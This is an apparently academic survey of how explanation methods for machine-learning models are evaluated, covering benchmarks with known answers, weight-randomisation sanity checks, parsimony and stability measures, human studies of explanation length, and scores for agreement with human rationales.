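*FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) provides more than 2,000 functions for testing automated explanation methods. A thousand work on numbers and a thousand on strings of text. The rest imitate parts of a language model, such as a neuron that responds to one topic or a module that recalls facts. One function returns a country's capital, or "undefined" if the country is in South America. Some of the numeric functions include noise or behave differently within a short interval.

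In the main experiment, a language model acts as an agent that chooses inputs, runs the function, looks at the outputs and writes a description. For the number and text functions, it also writes code that should behave the same way. One function responded to words about road transport, with outputs of 0.98 for "car", 0.41 for "bicycle", 0.13 for "train" and 0.0004 for "boat". An agent built on GPT-4 described it as selective for ground transportation vehicles, which was nearly right.

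The same agent did worse on a function that falls steeply from 9.7 to 0.7 around x = 5.7. It measured 8.05 at x = 5 and 3.81 at x = 6, but its description placed the fall between x = −6 and x = 0. The description was fluent and specific, and a reader without the true formula would have had to check it against the measurements to spot the mistake.

Schwettmann and colleagues scored code by comparing its outputs with those of the real function. To score a description in words, they gave it to a second language model with three examples of inputs and outputs, one from the real function and two from other functions. The model had to pick the example that fitted the description, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. The table gives GPT-4's success rates. In the last column, the agent began with ten sample words, two of them related to the function.

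| Type of function | Form of the answer | GPT-4 agent alone | With sample words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | Code | 33% | not tested |
| Text | Code | 23% | not tested |
| Text | Words | 82% | not tested |
| Topic neuron | Words | 56% | 89% |
| Factual relation | Words | 78% | 92% |

For the text functions, success was 23% when the code was scored and 82% when the description was scored. A vague description can pass because it only has to fit better than two unrelated examples, so knowing the right answer doesn't guarantee a strict score. For topic neurons, the sample words made a large difference, and GPT-4 reached 89% from them alone, without running any experiments. Without the samples, the agent tended to begin with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a neuron that responds only to *The New York Times*.

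Overall, the GPT-4 agent failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. Much stronger models have appeared since 2023, so these rates are out of date, but the difference between the two ways of scoring still matters to anyone who grades written explanations.

FIND tests descriptions of what a function does, but to test explanations of how a network does it, researchers need a network whose mechanism they know. Tracr, a compiler that DeepMind released in 2023, translates a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, so anyone can read what each part does from the program. But compiled weights are much tidier than learned ones, and a method that finds the mechanism in a compiled network may miss it in an ordinary one. InterpBench, from 2024, narrows this gap by training small transformers to carry out a specified mechanism. Researchers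 still choose that mechanism in advance, and a network trained without one may not have a mechanism that fits a short description.

### Scrambling the model's weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) presents a test that works on ordinary trained networks, for which the right heatmap is unknown. The test compares a trained network's heatmap with the heatmap for a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. If an attribution method produces the same heatmap for both, the heatmap can't depend on what the trained network learned.

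Their main version of the test gradually scrambles the network, replacing its weights with random numbers layer by layer from the last layer back to the input. After each layer, it computes the heatmap again and measures its similarity to the original. One measure is rank correlation, which is 1 if the pixels keep the same order of importance and about 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Another is SSIM, a standard measure of similarity between images.

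The gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation heatmap by the Grad-CAM one. The heatmaps from the two failed methods hardly changed, however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues scrambled. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using any model. People who judged heatmaps by eye had been misled because an outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the answer "bird".

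In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, this network was no more accurate than chance, yet guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. The researchers compare this with an explanation of CT scans that stays the same when the diagnoses are assigned at random.

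Integrated gradients gave a mixed result. In *A Note About* (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018), two of the method's inventors had already objected to an earlier version of the work. They blamed the method's apparent failure on two choices in the analysis, which were dropping the plus and minus signs from the importance numbers and counting blank pixels. With a black baseline, integrated gradients gives every black pixel an importance of exactly zero, whatever the network. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical digit image are black, so two heatmaps automatically agree on most of the image.

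When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels, the correlation fell from nearly 1 to about 0.4. They got roughly the same correlation by multiplying the same image by two unrelated sets of random numbers, so the remaining similarity came from the image. When they restored the signs, the correlation fell to 0. Adebayo and colleagues report results with and without signs in their full paper, and they also find that the signed correlation drops to about zero almost as soon as the scrambling begins. Yet the shape of the bird stays visible in the heatmap after several steps. Both sides accept that the numbers change and that a person looking at the heatmap might not notice.

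### Does failing the test show that a method is bad?

Yona and Greenfeld designed their planted tasks to challenge the verdict on guided backpropagation. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, and many ImageNet photographs have a single object in the middle. Even a random network may respond more to that object than to the background. A heatmap that marks the object could then be right for both the trained and random networks, so the similarity could not be used to judge the method. On tasks where the trained network had to use a different part of the image, guided backpropagation produced different heatmaps for the two networks and passed.

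This is a fair defence of guided backpropagation, but success on a constructed task may not carry over to natural photographs. The method found the espresso in the planted pairs, yet on natural photographs its heatmaps barely changed when the network's weights were scrambled. Someone who had seen only the planted tasks would have trusted the method on photographs where its heatmaps carry little information about training. The result of the scrambling test can also depend on how the tester scrambles the weights, according to *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021).

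*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) objects to using the scrambling test to rank methods. Binder and colleagues ran a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet images, replacing important patches with blurred ones. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the gradient and integrated gradients, although they had done worse on the scrambling test. Binder and colleagues attribute the conflict to two faults in the scrambling test.

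One fault is that noisy heatmaps score well. SSIM depends partly on how two heatmaps vary together, and two heatmaps of random noise don't. A heatmap of pure noise therefore appears to change completely when the network is scrambled, although it never contained any information. Gradients in deep networks resemble noise, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage.

The other fault is that scrambling from the last layer backwards leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. Binder and colleagues write the partly scrambled network as

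output = g(φ(x))

where x is the image, φ the lower layers, which keep their learned weights, and g the scrambled layers above them. If φ doesn't respond to a patch of lake, the output can't depend on the lake, whatever g does. A faithful heatmap should leave the lake blank both before and after scrambling.

Strong signals from φ also tend to stay strong. Binder and colleagues prove this for two equally large groups of units that feed into the same neuron, one at least ten times as active as the other. The chance that random weights make the weaker group's contribution exceed a positive contribution from the stronger one is at most about 3%. Some networks also have connections that skip layers and carry information past the scrambled weights. In ResNet-34, scrambling one layer left the scores for the 1,000 classes clearly correlated with the originals, so a heatmap that changed completely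 would have misrepresented the network.

Five of the six researchers had helped invent LRP, one of the methods their argument favors, just as Sundararajan and Taly had defended their own method. But the argument about noise doesn't rely on LRP, and anyone can check it by running the test on random heatmaps. The removal results are less conclusive because removal also has faults, as Binder and colleagues acknowledge. They keep Adebayo and colleagues' basic requirement that explanations should depend on the model's weights, but would use the test only for a yes-or-no answer.

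Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the ranking. One of their two versions averages each heatmap over 50 slightly noisy copies of the image, so that random specks cancel out. This made gradient-based methods look worse and narrowed the largest gap between methods on VGG-16 from about 0.38 to 0.34 in SSIM. The other version scrambles the whole network at once and doesn't compare the two heatmaps pixel by pixel. It measures how much more complex the heatmap becomes:

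score = (complexity after scrambling − complexity before) / complexity before

Complexity here is the entropy of the importance values, which is high when the values spread evenly over their range and low when most of them are alike. A hypothetical rise from 2.0 to 2.5 would give a score of 0.25, and higher scores are better. Under this version, guided backpropagation ranked above the gradient, the reverse of the 2018 result. Random heatmaps should rank last, but in some settings they scored slightly better than Grad-CAM or one form of LRP.

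Hedström and colleagues also rated the tests for reliability, on a scale where 1 is ideal. Across 16 comparisons, the original test scored between 0.52 and 0.69 and the complexity version between 0.55 and 0.74, so the change improved reliability only modestly. When the test was used as a yes-or-no check, every attribution method they tried passed, including guided backpropagation. The check still excludes an edge detector, but it no longer helps in choosing between commonly used methods.

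### Random networks and sparse autoencoders

The same control has since raised doubts about sparse autoencoders, a popular way of explaining language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that breaks down the model's internal activity into a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a concept the model has learned. There are too many features to describe by hand, so a language model writes a description of each one, and an automatic score measures how well the description predicts where the feature is active.

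Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on the Pythia language models, which range from 70 million to about 7 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. As a further control, they fed a trained model random noise in place of each word, so that no word had a consistent meaning, and descriptions for this control scored near chance. On the largest model, descriptions for the random copies scored about as well as those for the trained model. The gap was wider on the smallest model, and earlier work on single-layer networks had also found a clear difference between trained and random weights.

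The descriptions of features from random networks may well be true. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so a feature can respond reliably to one word and be correctly described as doing so. Heap and colleagues found that features from random networks mostly responded to one or a few words at every depth. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as expected if they represented more abstract concepts. Both kinds of feature can get high automatic scores, so a high average can't show that the autoencoder has found anything the model learned.

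*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) applies the control to the autoencoder rather than the language model. It compares fully trained autoencoders with baselines in which one part stays frozen at random values. When the researchers replaced the language model's internal activity with the autoencoder's reconstruction, these baselines disturbed the output only modestly more than trained autoencoders did. Baselines whose random part could be adjusted slightly did about as well as fully trained autoencoders, and sometimes better. In a test that used five features together to detect a concept, the frozen baselines trailed by only 3–8%. Without such a baseline, researchers can't tell how much of a good score on these tests came from training the features.

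## Are shorter and more stable explanations better for people?

An explanation can be true of a model but of little use to its reader, because it is too long to take in or changes too much between similar cases for anyone to learn from it. Researchers use parsimony and stability scores to catch these faults without testing on people. These scores are proxies, so they need to be validated on people. Doshi-Velez and Kim used sparsity, meaning the use of few features, as their example of a proxy, and others have since tested it.

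### Measures of parsimony

The simplest measures count things such as the features in an attribution, the conditions in a rule, or the questions on a decision tree's longest path (its depth). Different counts can give different answers, since a balanced tree of seven questions has a depth of three, but a tree that asks the same questions one after another has a depth of seven. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, point out that a tree with 5 nodes is obviously easier to read than one with 5,000. It is less obvious whether a designer should first reduce the number of nodes or the length of the paths.

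Counting works badly for attributions that give every feature at least a little importance. Bhatt, Weller and Moura (2020), in *Evaluating and Aggregating Feature-based Model Explanations*, instead measure how widely the importance is spread. They ignore the plus and minus signs, work out each feature's share of the total, and compute the entropy of the shares:

P(i) = |importance of feature i| / sum of all |importances|

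complexity = −Σ P(i) × ln P(i)

The result is 0 when one feature has all the importance. It is highest when all features have equal shares, where it equals the natural logarithm of the number of features. For the rejected loan applicant, the importances were −0.5 for debts, −0.3 for time in job and +0.1 for income. The shares are 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9, so the complexity is 0.94 out of a maximum of 1.10.

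Entropy and feature counts can also rank explanations differently. An explanation with two equally important features has an entropy of 0.69. One with ten features, where one has 91% of the importance and the others have 1% each, has an entropy of only 0.50, although most people would find two numbers easier to read than ten. Researchers still use the entropy measure, for example in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026).

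In *What Makes a Good Explanation?*, Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) define complexity as the mental effort an explanation demands, but they find that the formulas in use all measure size in some form. Experiments are needed to test whether size is a good guide to effort.

### Longer rules and new concepts

Lage and colleagues wrote sets of rules by hand and told participants that a machine-learning system had learned them by studying aliens. Some participants saw rules for recommending meals, and others saw rules for recommending medicines. One rule recommended either spices or both vegetables and grains for an alien that was calm, or was nodding in sunny weather. Participants had no prior knowledge of aliens, so they had to use the rules.

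There were three tasks. Participants chose a recommendation that fitted the rules (forward simulation), checked whether a given recommendation fitted, or decided whether the answer would change if one fact about the alien changed (a form of counterfactual simulation). The researchers varied three kinds of complexity:

- Length: 2, 5 or 10 lines, with 2 or 5 terms in each recommendation.
- Intermediate concepts: 1, 3 or 5 combinations of conditions that the reader had to work out on the way to the answer. The rules either defined each one under a name or spelled it out where it was needed.
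- Repetition: the same condition appeared in 2, 3, 4 or 5 places.

They recruited 900 people on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 367. Most of those excluded had failed the practice questions. The table shows the estimated extra time for a correct answer.

| Addition to the rules | Meals | Medicines |
|---|---|---|
| One more line | 1.0 s | 1.2 s |
| One more term in each recommendation | 1.6 s | 2.4 s |
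| One more intermediate concept | 5.9 s | 6.0 s |
| One more repetition of a condition | 0.9 s | 1.9 s |

At these rates, going from two lines to ten adds less time than adding two concepts. Concepts had a statistically significant effect for both meals and medicines, while repetition had no significant effect for either. Length had a significant effect for only one (meals according to the paper's text, medicines according to its p-values).

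Lage and colleagues found that participants took about 8 seconds longer with the meal rules and 13 seconds longer with the medicine rules when the concepts had names. They had expected names to save time, because people remember the letters CIAFBINSA more easily as CIA, FBI and NSA. Participants may have lost time looking up each definition and then finding where the rules used it. The letters are also easier to remember only because people already know the three agencies, whereas the concepts in the study were new.

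None of the changes had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Participants generally rated rules as harder to use when they took longer, but people who finished sooner also earned more per hour, which may have influenced the ratings. The changes might still affect accuracy when users are hurried, because Lage and colleagues had told participants to put accuracy before speed, and in their pilot studies a time limit made people much less accurate.

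These results suggest that some researchers have been reducing the wrong kind of complexity. Lage and colleagues note that work on rule sets has concentrated on keeping the rules from overlapping, which reduces repetition, the kind that mattered least. But the rules in their experiment were complete, whatever their length, so it measured only the time saved by reading less. Shortening a real explanation usually means leaving out part of what the model does.

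### Fewer features

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, tested sparsity more directly. In four experiments with 3,800 participants in total, people estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used either two features (number of bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the model's feature weights, and others saw only its predictions. On ordinary apartments the two models made the same rounded predictions, so any difference in behaviour had to come from how the model was presented.

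In the first experiment, 1,250 people took part, about a fifth of them without a model. The others guessed what the model would predict for each apartment, saw its actual prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. This produced three results:

- **Predicting the model.** People who saw the two-feature model with its weights made the best guesses.
- **Relying on the model.** They followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without weights. Following it more would have paid off, because on ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than the people using it.
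- **Noticing mistakes.** The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. People who could see this weight stayed closer to the wrong price than people who couldn't.

The second experiment repeated the first with prices typical of the whole country, and the results were much the same. In both, people who saw all eight features with their weights did worst at predicting the model's output and at estimating ordinary prices. The researchers had not planned that comparison, but it fits their explanation that people missed the model's mistakes because a screen full of numbers distracted them from the apartment.

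The third experiment measured reliance in another way, by asking for an estimate before and after participants saw the model's prediction:

weight of advice = |second estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who raises their estimate from $1.0 million to $1.2 million when the model predicts $1.4 million has a weight of advice of 0.5. Again there was no significant difference between the two-feature model with its weights shown and the eight-feature model with its weights hidden. This time, people who saw the weights were no worse at correcting the model's mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked at each apartment without the model.

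The fourth experiment used only the two-feature model and warned half of the participants when an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Visible weights again made unwarned participants worse at correcting the price, but made no significant difference for those who were warned. This supports the idea that the weights had drawn attention away from the apartment. It also means that visible weights on just two features were enough to distract people.

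Sparsity therefore worked as a proxy for how well people can predict a model, at least when they can see its weights, but not for how sensibly they rely on it. The number of features also had no strong effect on whether people noticed mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues caution that participants could see all eight facts about each apartment, so a model that ignored six of them may have looked too crude to trust. Researchers who report a sparser explanation should at least say which of these outcomes they expect it to improve.

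### What longer explanations offer

Other studies confirm that detailed explanations take time. In *Fool Me Once?* (2024), an experiment on clinical decisions, participants took an average of 36.0 seconds per case without an explanation and 43.1 seconds with combined text and visual explanations. They spent no more or less time when the explanation was wrong. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), on breast cancer care, warns that overly complex explanations can increase clinicians' mental load, but also cites a study that found no significant difference in mental load between people with and without explanations.

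Longer explanations can be worth the extra time. Lage and colleagues cite a 2013 study of a recommendation system by Kulesza and colleagues, in which people needed complete explanations to form an accurate picture of how the system worked. They also cite a study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, in which very detailed explanations increased trust but led people to rely on the system too much. Short or absent explanations prevented this but reduced trust. Doshi-Velez and Kim expected such differences between users and suggested that a domain expert may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms known facts to a smaller, more opaque one.

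One option is to adjust an explanation's length to the reader. *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes COGAM, a method that sets the amount of visual detail according to the user's likely mental load, with some loss of accuracy. A counterfactual explanation is sparse if it changes few features, and a later section compares this measure with people's ratings.

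### Measures of stability

A stability score compares the explanation for one input with the explanations for its neighbours. Yeh and colleagues, who also proposed infidelity, defined the most common version:

max-sensitivity = largest ‖E(x′) − E(x)‖ over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ r

E(x) is the list of importance numbers for input x, r is the size of the neighbourhood, and the double bars denote distance. A lower value is better. Bhatt and colleagues count only neighbours that get the same output from the model. They also define an average version, which is less affected by a single odd neighbour.

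Suppose the bank also rejects three applicants who closely resemble the original one (the numbers are invented):

| Applicant | Debts | Time in job | Income | Distance from the original explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 | |
| Earns 200 more | −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0 |
| Owes 100 more | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| One more month in job | −0.1 | −0.3 | −0.2 | 0.5 |

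The last distance is √(0.4² + 0² + 0.3²) = 0.5. Max-sensitivity is therefore 0.5, and the average over the three neighbours is 0.2. Another version divides each distance by the size of the change in the input, so the same change in the explanation counts for more when the inputs are closer together. The tester then has to decide how a change of one month in a job compares with a change of 100 in debt.

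Stability can conflict with simplicity. Bhatt and colleagues prove that a weighted average of two explanation methods has an average sensitivity no higher than the same weighted average of the two methods' sensitivities. But if one method gives all the importance to the first feature and the other gives it all to the second, each has a complexity of 0, while their equal average has the highest complexity possible for two features.

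### Stable for the wrong reason

*Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019) observes that a method which gives the same explanation for every input is perfectly stable, even if the explanation is wrong. At the bank, such a method could tell every rejected applicant that debts were the only reason. Its max-sensitivity would be 0, and so would its complexity, because it names a single feature. These are the best possible scores, and the method would get them without using the model. The weight-scrambling test would reveal the problem, because the explanation would stay the same after the weights were scrambled.

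A faithful method can also get a poor score because it correctly shows that the model treats similar inputs differently. *ExSum* (2022) gives the example of a decision tree whose first split is at a value of about 3. Inputs with 2.99 and 3.01 go down different branches, which may use completely different features. Similarly, the bank's model in the table above might judge people with less than nine months in their job mainly on debts and everyone else mainly on income. The explanation should then differ between an applicant with eight months and one with nine. Comparing only applicants with the same outcome doesn't solve the problem, since the bank rejects both of these applicants for different reasons.

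Sometimes the explanation is at fault. Attributions based on noisy gradients, for example, can change much faster than the model's output. Subhash and colleagues note that averaging the explanations of nearby inputs can then improve both stability and faithfulness. A stability score alone can't distinguish this case from the decision tree. Laugel and colleagues make the same point about counterfactuals, which may differ between neighbours because the method is unreliable or because the model's decision boundary is irregular. Subhash and colleagues therefore recommend making explanations as stable as possible without making them less faithful.

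### Do people need stable explanations?

The usual argument for stability is that people expect similar cases to have similar important factors, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) states. Subhash and colleagues add that someone who wrongly applies one case's explanation to a similar case may make a bad decision. For example, a clerk who has just read that one applicant was rejected because of debts could tell the next applicant to pay off a loan, even though the model rejected her because of her income. Another argument, about security, is that an attacker could invisibly alter a medical scan so that the diagnosis stays the same but the heatmap no longer marks the tumour.

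These are good reasons to test stability on people, but experiments that vary only the stability of an explanation and measure understanding or decisions are very hard to find, and there may be none. Subhash and colleagues cite two papers for the claim that stability increases trust, but they don't describe an experiment behind it. Even if the claim is right, people might trust an explanation that never changes as much as a faithful one.

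*Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* describes the nearest evidence, an experiment by Arora and colleagues. Participants edited hotel reviews to make the language model BERT less confident in its prediction, while keeping the opinion clear to a human reader. LIME and integrated gradients explanations of individual reviews didn't help them. A simple linear model trained to imitate BERT's predictions did help, and its weights are the same for every review. An unchanging explanation can evidently be useful if it describes the model well enough. But this one also covered all reviews rather than one at a time, so the experiment can't show how much of the benefit came from stability.

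## How is agreement with human expectations scored?

People also expect an explanation to point to the parts of an input that they would consider important, such as the tumour in a scan or the praise in a favourable review. To measure this, researchers first have people mark the parts of an input that justify the right answer. These marks are called the human rationale. A program then scores how closely the explanation of the model's output matches the marks. Researchers can reuse the marks, so scoring another explanation method takes very little work.

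### Where the marks come from

Some datasets contain marks made for this purpose. Annotators highlight the words that support an answer, as in the ERASER benchmark of DeYoung and colleagues, or write a sentence justifying it. Dembinsky and colleagues note that researchers also reuse annotations made for another purpose, such as boxes drawn around objects. Nauta and colleagues also list landmarks and maps of human attention. According to Jin and colleagues (2023) in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, another AI model that locates the relevant object can supply the marks in place of human annotators.

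A reused box can poorly reflect what people expect. A box around a dog shows where the dog is, but someone asked how they recognised it might mark only the ears and muzzle. If these fill a tenth of the box, a heatmap that marks exactly those parts covers only a tenth of the reference, although most people would find it sensible. Similarly, if an annotator highlights only "wonderful" in a review that also contains "superb", an explanation that highlights only "superb" gets no credit.

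### Four ways to compare

Let M be the set of pixels or words that the explanation marks and H the set that people marked. The bars below mean "the number of items in". Intersection over union, or IoU, divides the items in both sets by the items in either:

IoU = |M ∩ H| / |M ∪ H|

It is 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 if they don't overlap.

For text, researchers often use token-level F1, where a token is a word or part of a word. It combines precision, the share of the explanation's words that people also marked, with recall, the share of people's words that the explanation found:

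F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × |M ∩ H| / (|M| + |H|)

In the invented review "The plot drags, but the acting is superb and the music wonderful", an annotator marks "acting is superb" and "music wonderful", five words in total. The explanation marks "drags", "superb" and "wonderful". Two words match, so precision is 2/3, recall is 2/5 and F1 is 0.50. If the annotator had marked only "superb" and "wonderful", the same explanation would have scored 0.80. The instructions to annotators can therefore affect the score as much as the explanation does.

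IoU for the first version of the review is 2/6, or 0.33. On a single input, F1 equals 2 × IoU / (1 + IoU), so F1 is higher than IoU except when both are 0 or 1, and the two scores always rank explanations of that input in the same order.

The pointing game, used mainly for images, looks only at the most important pixel. It counts a hit if that pixel falls inside the region people marked and a miss if it doesn't:

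pointing game = hits / (hits + misses)

*Explaining What Machines See* (2025) reports that researchers usually average the result over all the classes in a dataset. A heatmap can score a hit in the pointing game with one well-placed pixel, even if it is wrong everywhere else. An energy-based version avoids this by dividing the total importance inside the region by the total importance across the whole image. Testers can use the same calculation for a planted object.

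Rank correlation suits cases where people put the features in order instead of choosing some of them. Spearman's version, for n features without ties, is

ρ = 1 − 6 × Σ d² / (n × (n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a feature's two ranks. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. For the rejected loan applicant, the attribution ranked debts first, time in job second and income third. A loan officer who expected debts, income and time in job, in that order, would agree with it to the extent of 1 − 6 × 2 / 24 = 0.50. Nauta and colleagues warn that critics have found faults in the common correlation measures. Kendall's tau, an alternative to Spearman's, can mislead at the tail end of a distribution, for instance.

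IoU and F1 also depend on a cut-off for how many pixels or words count as marked. *Unpacking the Evaluators* (2026) examines how such settings affect the scores.

### The hospital label

Suppose a classifier looks for a lung disease in X-rays (the case is invented). One hospital treats most of the severe cases and prints its name in the corner of every image. During training, the classifier learns to rely on that label. A radiologist has outlined the lesion in one of these X-rays, which covers 100 pixels, and two methods explain the classifier's output:

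| Explanation | Pixels marked | Of these, in the lesion | IoU | F1 | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful: marks the label | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 | miss |
| Unfaithful: marks the lesion and its surroundings | 150 | 80 | 0.47 | 0.64 | hit |

The unfaithful explanation's IoU is 80 / (150 + 100 − 80) = 80/170, or about 0.47. If the tester kept only the explanation's 100 most important pixels and 75 of them lay in the lesion, the IoU would rise to 75/125, or 0.60, with no change to the heatmap.

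The explanation that is wrong about the model does better on all three scores. Nauta and colleagues give the similar case of a classifier that tells huskies from wolves by the snow in the background.

Dembinsky and colleagues relay advice from earlier work to score only inputs that the model classifies correctly and confidently, so that the model's errors don't count against the explanation. That advice wouldn't help with the X-ray, because the label leads the classifier to the right answer. They also warn that a method that marks the centre of every picture can score well, presumably because photographers tend to put their subject there. Testers can guard against this by reporting the score of a fixed central patch for comparison.

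### Written explanations and agreement between methods

For written explanations, the reference is usually a sentence that a person wrote. BLEU and ROUGE, two scores from research on machine translation and summarisation, count the words and short phrases that the model's explanation shares with the reference. BLEU is closer to precision and ROUGE to recall.

Word overlap is only a rough measure of shared meaning. If the reference for the loan applicant is "her debts are too high for her income", the explanation "she owes more than she can repay" gives nearly the same reason but shares no words with it. "Her debts are not too high for her income" contains all eight words of the reference and contradicts it. Nauta and colleagues note that both scores correlate with people's judgements of a text's fluency, so they partly measure the quality of the writing.

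When nobody has marked the inputs, researchers sometimes compare one explanation method with another. They may use an established method as the reference, often SHAP, which estimates Shapley values, or they may compare several methods and assume that any agreement reflects something real. Nauta and colleagues count such comparisons as a measure of plausibility, and *EXCODER* (2026), a paper on classifying time series, follows them.

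This score is only weakly linked to human expectations, because it measures agreement with methods that researchers already trust. Dembinsky and colleagues cite a warning that methods may agree because they share the same biases. Two methods may also disagree without either being wrong. For the bank's readable formula, the gradient and integrated gradients were both correct but ranked the three features in opposite orders, which gives a rank correlation of −1.

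### How common these scores are

Jin and colleagues cite figures from Nauta and colleagues' review of papers from 2014 to 2020. Of the 181 papers that introduced an explanation method and evaluated it quantitatively, 68 (38%) measured plausibility. Jin and colleagues also cite a study of 25 machine-learning practitioners, 32% of whom had chosen an explanation method for its plausibility.

Dembinsky and colleagues' inventory, which runs to January 2025, is the closest to a newer count. Of its 362 papers, 69 compared explanations with human annotations, 19 compared them with other methods' explanations, and another 50 used synthetic data with a known answer. These figures leave out papers that only apply an existing score, so we can't tell from them whether the practice has become more or less common since 2020.

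### Criteria from experts

Annotating individual inputs is expensive when the annotators have to be surgeons or astronomers. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You and colleagues, 2025) mentions one study in which seven physicians annotated just 18 explanations of sepsis diagnoses. Larger medical benchmarks have experts write a marking scheme for each example, but those schemes can't be used on new examples. T-FIX instead asks experts what matters for a task as a whole, so its criteria apply to any written explanation for that task.

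T-FIX covers seven tasks in cosmology, psychology and medicine. For each task, OpenAI's o3 deep research, a language model with a research tool, drafted a list of criteria from the academic literature. Ten experts then removed wrong or irrelevant criteria, added missing ones and refined the rest. One criterion for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is that the condition is more likely to progress rapidly in people over 65.

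The experts left about 90% of the drafted criteria unchanged. This may mean the drafts were good, but the experts may also have missed gaps, since it is easier to approve a list than to notice what it lacks. Havaldar and colleagues acknowledge that they had only a few experts for each domain. Those experts reached consensus, and anyone who disagrees can substitute other criteria.

A second language model, GPT-5-mini, does the scoring in four stages:

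1. It splits the explanation into separate claims and merges those that repeat each other.
2. It removes claims that the input doesn't support or that don't help to explain the prediction. On average, 77% of claims survive.
3. For each criterion, it gathers the related claims and grades them together as a complete match (1), a partial match (0.5) or no match (0).
4. Each claim gets the highest grade of any group it belongs to, and the final score is the average over all the original claims. Removed claims count as 0.

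In symbols, for an explanation with n claims:

score = (1/n) × Σ (highest grade among the groups that contain claim i)

The third stage grades claims in groups because some criteria need several facts at once. SIRS, for example, is a set of warning signs that includes temperature and heart rate. The fourth stage uses the highest grade because a claim can be central to one criterion and only loosely related to another, and the loose match shouldn't reduce its credit. An invented explanation of a high sepsis risk shows how this works:

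| Claim | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The temperature is 102°F | Part of a complete match with the SIRS criterion | 1 |
| The heart rate is 118 | Part of the same match | 1 |
| The lactate level is somewhat raised | Partial match with the lactate criterion | 0.5 |
| The patient is 37 | No match with the criterion on age | 0 |
| The patient looks distressed | Removed, because the record contains no such observation | 0 |

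The score is 2.5/5, or 0.50. Deleting the last three claims would raise it to 1, even though the explanation would no longer mention lactate. The score therefore behaves like precision, penalising irrelevant claims but not missing criteria that an expert would have used.

Havaldar and colleagues had two annotators check the scoring on each of 35 examples. The annotators, doctoral students in machine learning whom the experts had trained, showed moderate to substantial agreement with the program. The experts reviewed 10 to 20 examples per task and largely agreed with the program's grades, although the medical tasks required extra rounds of revision to the instructions.

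The main experiment tested six language models, accessed in January 2026, on 100 examples per task. Each model answered under four prompt styles, ranging from a plain request for an explanation to instructions to break the problem into smaller questions. The table gives the lowest and highest average scores among the 24 combinations of model and prompt style.

| Task | Lowest | Highest | Model with the highest score |
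|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating properties of the universe from maps of matter | 0.63 | 0.91 | GPT-5.2 |
| Classifying objects by their changing brightness | 0.54 | 0.89 | GPT-5-mini |
| Rating politeness | 0.64 | 0.90 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
| Naming the emotion in a comment | 0.66 | 0.92 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Finding safe areas in gallbladder surgery | 0.51 | 0.77 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
| Predicting cardiac arrest | 0.22 | 0.68 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
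| Predicting sepsis | 0.30 | 0.56 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |

Medicine was clearly harder, and the more elaborate prompts didn't consistently help. One of the six models also served as the judge, but the top and bottom of the ranking stayed largely the same when Havaldar and colleagues tried two other judges. Newer models have appeared since, so the scores may be out of date.

Havaldar and colleagues found no consistent relationship between these scores and how often a model answered correctly. They had enough data to detect a correlation of 0.30 or more. The scoring uses only the input, the answer and the explanation, so it does not measure what the model relied on. A model that predicted sepsis from a hospital's name could score 1 by citing the patient's temperature and heart rate.

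### Is this evaluation without people?

Researchers disagree about how to classify such scores. Dembinsky and colleagues left human-centred evaluations out of their inventory but kept comparisons with human annotations. Nauta and colleagues also list these comparisons among the methods that need no user study. Jin and colleagues classify plausibility as human-grounded, whether a program or a person makes the comparison, because people's prior knowledge sets the standard.

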